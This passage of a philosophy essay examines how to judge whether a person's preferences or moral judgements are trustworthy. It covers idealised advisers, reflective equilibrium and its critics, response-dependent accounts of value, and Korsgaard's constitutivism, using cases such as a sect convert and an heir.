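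This is progress, because the rule classifies some choices as mistakes even though the procedures don't agree on everything. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it gives no guidance where there is conflict. Admitting more procedures can remove rankings but never add them. If every way of changing someone's mind were admissible, the rule might give her no guidance at all, since a blow to the head might make her want to eat bricks. Deciding which procedures to admit therefore brings back the question of which changes are improvements. Going by what most procedures favour wouldn't avoid that question, because someone would have to decide how to count them, including whether reading ten similar novels counts as one procedure or ten.

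Perhaps philosophers should tolerate some vagueness. Some men are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Lonnie should avoid milk on any reasonable account of full information, and an adviser needn't settle the puzzles about first kisses before telling him so. Vagueness does little harm when it affects only borderline cases. The novel is different, because the altruist wants to know whether to remain an altruist, and the answer could change almost everything she does.

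Carlsmith suggests treating improved selves as advisers and deciding for oneself how far to trust each one, rather than looking for one whose verdict is binding. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self's values, even if every idealisation procedure led to them.

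This ends the regress at a decision, but the decision may seem arbitrary. Carlsmith answers that choosing whom to become is unlike picking one of two identical tins, because the person isn't indifferent between the results, but he admits he has no full account of how such choices work. He also gives up part of what made the idealising view attractive. The altruist can still be wrong about what is in a glass or what a charity does with her money, but she may have no way to be wrong about whether to trust the self who has read the novel.

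Deciding for oneself is also less help to a judge, or to parents like the convert's, who have to assess someone else's decision.

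## Reflective equilibrium and accounts that accept the circle

Anyone who assesses another person's decision relies on her own moral judgements. A judge may be certain that nobody should force treatment on a competent adult, but less sure about a recruit who gives away her savings. A common way to test such judgements is to look for principles that would explain them and, where a principle and a judgement conflict, to revise whichever seems weaker. John Rawls called the intended result *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

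The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already described the same back-and-forth in logic, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People give up a rule if it allows an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Rules and inferences then justify each other. Goodman admitted that this looked flagrantly circular but called the circle virtuous.

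### From judgements to principles and back

Scanlon, in *Rawls on Justification* (2006), explains how reflective equilibrium works. A person begins by selecting her *considered judgements*. For Rawls, these are judgements she holds confidently and steadily over time, and makes when she knows the relevant facts, can concentrate, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Next she looks for principles that would have led her to the same judgements if she had simply applied them. Her first attempt will probably fail, so she keeps revising the principles, the judgements or both until nothing conflicts. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls wanted but doubted anyone could fully reach, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects.

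The initial selection is a largely content-neutral filter, although it applies to judgements instead of preferences. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), uses the word "filter" for this step.

Suppose Iris and Omar sit on a hospital ethics committee and want to know when anyone may overrule an adult for her own good. They discuss three cases. The man with the nut allergy has ordered his cake without knowing what is in it. A climber who grew up among mountaineers who mocked anyone who stayed in the valley wants to climb a peak, and knows how dangerous it is. An heir who grew up in a closed sect wants to give its leader her entire inheritance, and knows what it is worth.

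| | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgements | Take the cake away; let the climber go | Take the cake away; let the climber go; stop the heir |
| First principle | Never overrule an adult | Overrule only wishes that rest on a factual mistake |
| Conflict | The cake | The heir |
| Revised principle | Overrule only wishes that rest on a factual mistake | Also overrule wishes that the person never had a chance to question |
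| Further revision | None needed | The new principle covers the climber too, so he gives up that judgement |
| Final verdicts | Overrule the man with the allergy only | Overrule all three |

Omar and Iris have both reached equilibrium, but they disagree about the climber and the heir. In a wide equilibrium they would also have to consider each other's arguments. Omar could point out that the heir learned everything she knows about money from the sect, and Iris could reply that few people have ever questioned their deepest wishes. One of them might then change their mind, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Rawls accepted that even a single person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she started and how her reflection proceeded.

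Scanlon says that someone can be well informed and apply the method conscientiously without being justified in accepting the principles she ends up with, so he does not infer that Iris and Omar are both right. When two people disagree, he thinks they should trace the disagreement back to where it began and ask who made the better decision at that point. Iris and Omar's disagreement began before either of them proposed a principle. Iris had also felt that someone should stop the heir, but too hesitantly for the feeling to count as a considered judgement.

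The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected to the requirement that people start only from judgements they hold with confidence. He argued that a lack of confidence in a judgement may lead someone to drop it later, but gives no reason to ignore it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who feels a faint attraction to equality. If he has to discard his hesitant judgements before he begins, he loses the ones most likely to correct his views.

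### Kelly and McGrath's dilemma

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010) that no filter on the starting judgements can do what reflective equilibrium needs. If the filter is stated without normative words such as "reasonable" and requires only states like calm and confidence, a calm and confident person could start from the judgement that everyone is morally required to kill at random now and then, and keep it by adjusting his other beliefs to fit. If the filter admits only reasonable judgements, someone has to find out which judgements are reasonable before applying the method, although the method was supposed to provide their justification.

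Kelly and McGrath compare this with research on fruit flies. A scientist who began with baseless assumptions about the flies would have to give up those assumptions if she applied the best scientific methods correctly. They doubt that reflective equilibrium offers the same protection.

Rawls's conditions don't fit entirely on one side of the dilemma. "Calm" and "confident" are psychological terms, but Rawls also requires knowledge of the "relevant" facts, and Firth made his ideal observer omniscient to avoid the word "relevant".

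Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reply that Kelly and McGrath pay too much attention to the starting point and too little to the revisions. To reach a wide equilibrium, the man who believes in random killing has to find principles that cover a broad range of cases, give each of his other commitments the weight it really has for him, and answer arguments from human rights and the golden rule, so he can't simply declare every objection mistaken. Rechnitzer and Schmidt can't prove that his judgement would fail, but they think it is extremely unlikely to survive. They accept that if it did, he could reasonably hold it, though other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

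Their reply works well for random killing, because so many ordinary beliefs count against it, but less well for a judgement that belongs to a whole outlook. The convert believes that doubt is selfish, that the leader is wise, that her family is jealous, and that life before the workshops was empty. These beliefs support one another and explain much of her experience. Her outlook could be systematic as well as consistent, and she may have already lost the commitments that counted against it.

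Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the filter. One of their reasons is that the requirement of impartiality might exclude a victim's judgement that someone is treating her unfairly, since she has a personal interest in the answer. They allow that a particular inquiry may need a filter, but anyone who uses one would first have to justify it by applying reflective equilibrium, without a filter, to the question of filters. They say this avoids circularity.

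It avoids having a filter approve itself, but the people who choose the filter still use judgements they already have. If the convert did this exercise, she might sincerely conclude that judgements formed away from the group deserve no weight, while her parents might conclude the same about judgements formed inside it. Each side would have justified its filter without using that filter, and each filter would exclude the other side's evidence.

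### Whether the starting points deserve trust

Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that confidence in a moral belief is no sign that it is credible. Making confident beliefs agree with each other doesn't help, because a novel can be consistent too. As Scanlon quotes him, Brandt thought some of the starting beliefs had to be "initially credible – and not merely initially believed", for some reason other than their coherence.

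An astrologer could revise the judgements about star signs that he is surest of until they agreed, and still have no reason to believe any of them. Scanlon replies that astrology depends on false causal claims about how the stars affect people's characters. To answer doubts about astrology, the astrologer would have to bring his judgements into equilibrium with physics and psychology, and they would fail. The comparison with astrology therefore undermines moral judgements only if they rest on a similarly false claim, and "Slavery is wrong" doesn't obviously rest on one. But avoiding conflict with physics is a fairly low standard, and Iris's and Omar's principles both meet it.

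In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Peter Singer gave a more specific reason to distrust moral intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Using brain scans, Joshua Greene and his colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that people evolved a strong reaction to killing at close quarters because our ancestors could kill that way, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until recently. He sees no reason to trust this reaction, since how long a way of killing has existed makes no moral difference.

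Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can accept all this. Someone who finds Singer persuasive can treat his theory as part of the background and revise her judgement about the footbridge. Singer objects that the method then becomes almost empty, since its defenders can absorb any criticism by adding it to the list of things to reflect on. Scanlon calls the charge "largely correct" but doesn't think it damages the method much. The method still forbids declaring one class of judgements justified in advance or leaving a class of considered judgements out of the process.

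Singer's argument also gives Scanlon some help. When Singer says that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter morally, he is relying on a moral judgement of which he is confident, not on a fact about evolution. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so some appeal to human judgement is unavoidable. If so, critics who attack one set of judgements have to trust another, which is a good reason not to reject the method merely because it starts from judgements. But Brandt had asked for a reason to believe that the judgements are sound, and this argument doesn't provide one.

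How serious that gap is depends on what reflective equilibrium is for. It might only describe someone's moral outlook, as a grammarian describes rules that native speakers follow but can't state. Scanlon points out that Rawls sometimes described it this way. Someone can describe a sect's outlook accurately without proving that the outlook is right. A person deciding what to believe needs more, and Scanlon distinguishes between her being justified in holding a principle and the principle itself being justified. She may be justified in holding it because she has good grounds and no reason to doubt them, even if the principle is unjustified because of something she couldn't have known.

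Scanlon later seemed tempted by the bolder claim that the standards of a subject determine what is true in it, and not only what it is reasonable to believe. According to a review of his 2014 book *Being Realistic About Reasons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he is undecided between the two views. If the standards determine only reasonable belief, a properly reached equilibrium can still be wrong. If they determine the truth, Scanlon faces a version of Enoch's question to idealisers about why one procedure should have that power and not another.

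### What revising everything can do

Rawls called even the firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, "provisional fixed points". Everyone has to reason from some judgements, but any of them may later be revised. This removes one objection to a stopping point, that it is permanently exempt from review. Whether it also removes the circularity depends on what people can use to review their judgements.

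Suppose the convert has twenty judgements about loyalty, doubt and family, and she keeps giving up whichever one conflicts with the most others. If three of them came from the workshops and conflict with the rest, she will discard those three. But if eighteen came from the workshops, she will discard the two she brought from home, even though she is just as willing to revise any of her judgements. Revision therefore corrects isolated distortions well, but when distortion is widespread it can remove the judgements that escaped it.

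Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium after Rawls, tried to prevent background theories from adding illusory support. The Stanford entry gives an example. A woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and proposes a principle to that effect. She then argues that nobody should be badly off except through her own choices, and that nobody is truly responsible for her choices. Together these theories support the principle. But her only ground for denying responsibility is her original conviction, so the theory of free will adds no support.

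Daniels therefore required background theories to draw at least some support from judgements other than those that support the principle. The philosopher Michael DePaul thought this requirement unnecessary, because anyone who invented her theories to fit her moral judgements wouldn't be following the method honestly. But a person can invent theories this way without noticing. The convert may sincerely regard her theory of human selfishness as a discovery about psychology, even though her only evidence for it is that it makes sense of her new convictions.

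Outside evidence can reveal mistakes in views that are in equilibrium, as it did for the gambler when the journal exposed a fabricated study. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised such a case against Goodman in 1980. Many people believe that after a long run of black at roulette, red is due. Their inferences match this rule, so the two are in equilibrium, but the rule is wrong. Catherine Elgin answers that a wide equilibrium includes other people's results, including probability theory, which shows the mistake. A few thousand spins of the wheel would show it too. Surprising evidence can also bear on moral principles, for example evidence about what a policy does to people, but no comparable test would show whether Iris or Omar is right about the heir.

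Because every judgement is revisable, the method's users must consider every critic's objections, and they can't defend a judgement by calling it basic. But revisability also leaves them with no assurance that reflection will lead different people to the same conclusions, or that the conclusions they reach will be good.

### When neither the value nor the response comes first

Principles and judgements depend on each other for justification in reflective equilibrium. David Wiggins and John McDowell found a similar mutual dependence in the concept of value, and neither considered it a defect.

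In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins starts from the idea that something is good if it is fit to be approved of. He thinks approval, in turn, can't be explained without mentioning goodness. Amusement, for example, has to be described as the response to finding something funny. Calling it a bodily state that ends in laughter is not enough, since tickling can produce laughter too. But the funny is itself whatever makes amusement appropriate. Wiggins holds that such properties and responses come in pairs that develop together. People begin by laughing at similar things, then argue about whether a joke is really funny, and become more discriminating as they argue. As their sense of humour changes, so does what they count as funny.

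McDowell makes a related point about danger and fear in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985). A dangerous thing *merits* fear, whereas a harmless spider can cause fear without meriting it. He treats virtue the same way, as meriting approval and not merely producing it. In "Projection and Truth in Ethics" (1987), he calls this a no-priority view, because it explains neither the value nor the response in terms of the other.

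Both philosophers are writing for people who already have the concept "funny", and who may learn something from seeing how closely it is tied to a human reaction. The circle would be a serious fault if either were trying to teach the word to someone who had never been amused. People can also make progress in disputes despite the circle, because they don't need a definition of humour to do so. If Omar doesn't laugh at a joke, Iris can explain the pun he missed. If she laughs at a cruel joke, he can ask her to imagine being its victim, and she may stop finding it funny.

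The account still depends heavily on the word "merit". Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pointed out in 2000 that a response can be inappropriate for reasons unrelated to the value in question. It may be rude to laugh at a joke during a funeral, but that doesn't make the joke unfunny. It is hard to specify the kind of appropriateness that matters for humour without saying that a joke merits laughter, in this sense, when it is funny.

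An outsider will also want to know which community's pair of value and response to trust. A sect may have a practice of reverence and an idea of holiness that have grown together over generations. Its members argue about whether particular acts are holy. They can improve their judgements within the practice, as people with a sense of humour can, and some become very discerning. McDowell would say that nobody can assess such a practice from outside all evaluative outlooks, and he is probably right. Outsiders must then criticise the sect from within their own outlook, as the convert's parents were already doing.

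### Saying who is suitable

A philosopher who wants to define good by reference to judges could say that a thing is good if suitable judges would approve of it. The proposal tells us something only if we can learn what "suitable" means. Crispin Wright examined this condition in "Moral Values, Projection and Secondary Qualities" (1988) and in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Simplified a little, his formula is:

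if *S* judges in conditions *C* whether *x* is good, then *x* is good if and only if *S* judges that it is.

If *C* stands for "whatever it takes to judge correctly", the formula is true, but so is the same formula for any other subject. For example, if someone has whatever it takes to judge correctly whether Peru contains an even number of beetles, then the number is even if and only if she judges that it is. But that doesn't make the number depend on her opinion. Wright therefore requires a *substantial* specification of *C*, one that describes the conditions in enough detail that it is a real question whether meeting them is sufficient for judging correctly. He also requires that we can tell whether someone meets the conditions without first settling which things have the property she is judging.

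Colour does quite well on this test. The conditions can specify daylight and typical human eyesight, and an optician can check a person's eyes without deciding what colour the object in question is. Morality does worse, because a suitable moral judge presumably has to be fair, compassionate and alert to other people's claims, and whether someone is fair is already a moral question. Wright took this to be an important difference between moral qualities and colours.

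Wiggins and McDowell can legitimately answer the charge of emptiness by saying that they never claimed that the responses determine the values, so they don't have to describe the judges in neutral terms. But this also means that their account can't serve as a preference filter. A court using it to decide whether to respect the heir's wish would learn only that it should do so if the wish merits respect.

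A specification of suitable judges can be partial. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key shows, independently of anyone's opinion of the wine, that the two men could detect things other people missed. It can't show that a hint of leather makes wine worse. In the same way, facts can establish that a moral judge noticed what a decision would do to a child or understood what a patient said. That rules out some judges, but two who notice everything may still weigh it differently, as C's psychiatrists and her judge may have done.

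### A commitment that nobody who acts can avoid

If people can't agree on who is a suitable judge, they might look for a commitment that every judge has, whatever else she values. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that there is one.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. They find reasons in what Korsgaard calls *practical identities*, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or a citizen.
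3. Anyone can shed a particular identity, but she must have some identities, because without them she would have no reasons to act.
4. She needs them because she is a human being who reflects and chooses. By treating any identity as a source of reasons, she therefore treats her own humanity, her capacity to reflect and choose, as valuable.

If this is right, anyone who acts for a reason must value her own capacity to choose. Korsgaard also argues that she must then value it in others, because reasons are shared. This capacity seems a far less arbitrary stopping point than a favourite intuition, because a sceptic who asks whether it is worth anything is using it to ask. The argument also seems to support some of the filters that other theories could justify only by appealing to what people care about. For example, recruiters who teach that doubt is selfish are attacking the capacity that makes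 any of their converts' reasons possible.

The last step is open to challenge. A person choosing a meal relies on being able to choose, but people rely on many things they value only as means, or barely value. In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen objected that practical identities can also support dreadful obligations. He imagined a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it when it requires a murder. Korsgaard accepted that the mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, but she thought he would have to give up his role if he reflected far enough. That conclusion depends on her argument about other people's humanity, which is more controversial than the argument about his own.

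In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch raised a different objection to the whole strategy. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent, someone who acts, without valuing her own capacity to choose. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but doesn't value this capacity. If someone tells the shmagent that what she does isn't really action, she can ask why she should be an agent and not a shmagent. Similarly, a man who pushes chess pieces around without trying to win may not be playing chess, but this alone gives him no reason to start playing.

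Unlike chess, however, acting seems not to be optional. Luca Ferrero pressed this difference in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009). A person can stop playing chess and do something else, but she can't leave agency that way, because doing something else is still acting. Even someone who asks whether to be an agent is looking for a reason, so she is already exercising agency. The shmagent's question therefore seems impossible to ask from outside agency.

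Enoch replied in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. This seems right where the inability is merely psychological. A gambler's inability to get up from the table doesn't make the next hand worth playing. Ferrero's point about deliberation is harder to dismiss, because the gambler could find a reason to ignore the game only by deliberating, and nobody can assess deliberation from outside it. But this shows only that a sceptic can't state her doubt without relying on what she doubts. That would be true whether or not the capacity to choose had any value, so it isn't evidence that the capacity is valuable.

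A judge could agree with Korsgaard and still not know whether to stop the heir from giving everything to the leader. Stopping her would override her capacity to choose, but allowing the gift might leave her with very little chance to use that capacity again, so Iris and Omar could both claim to be protecting it.
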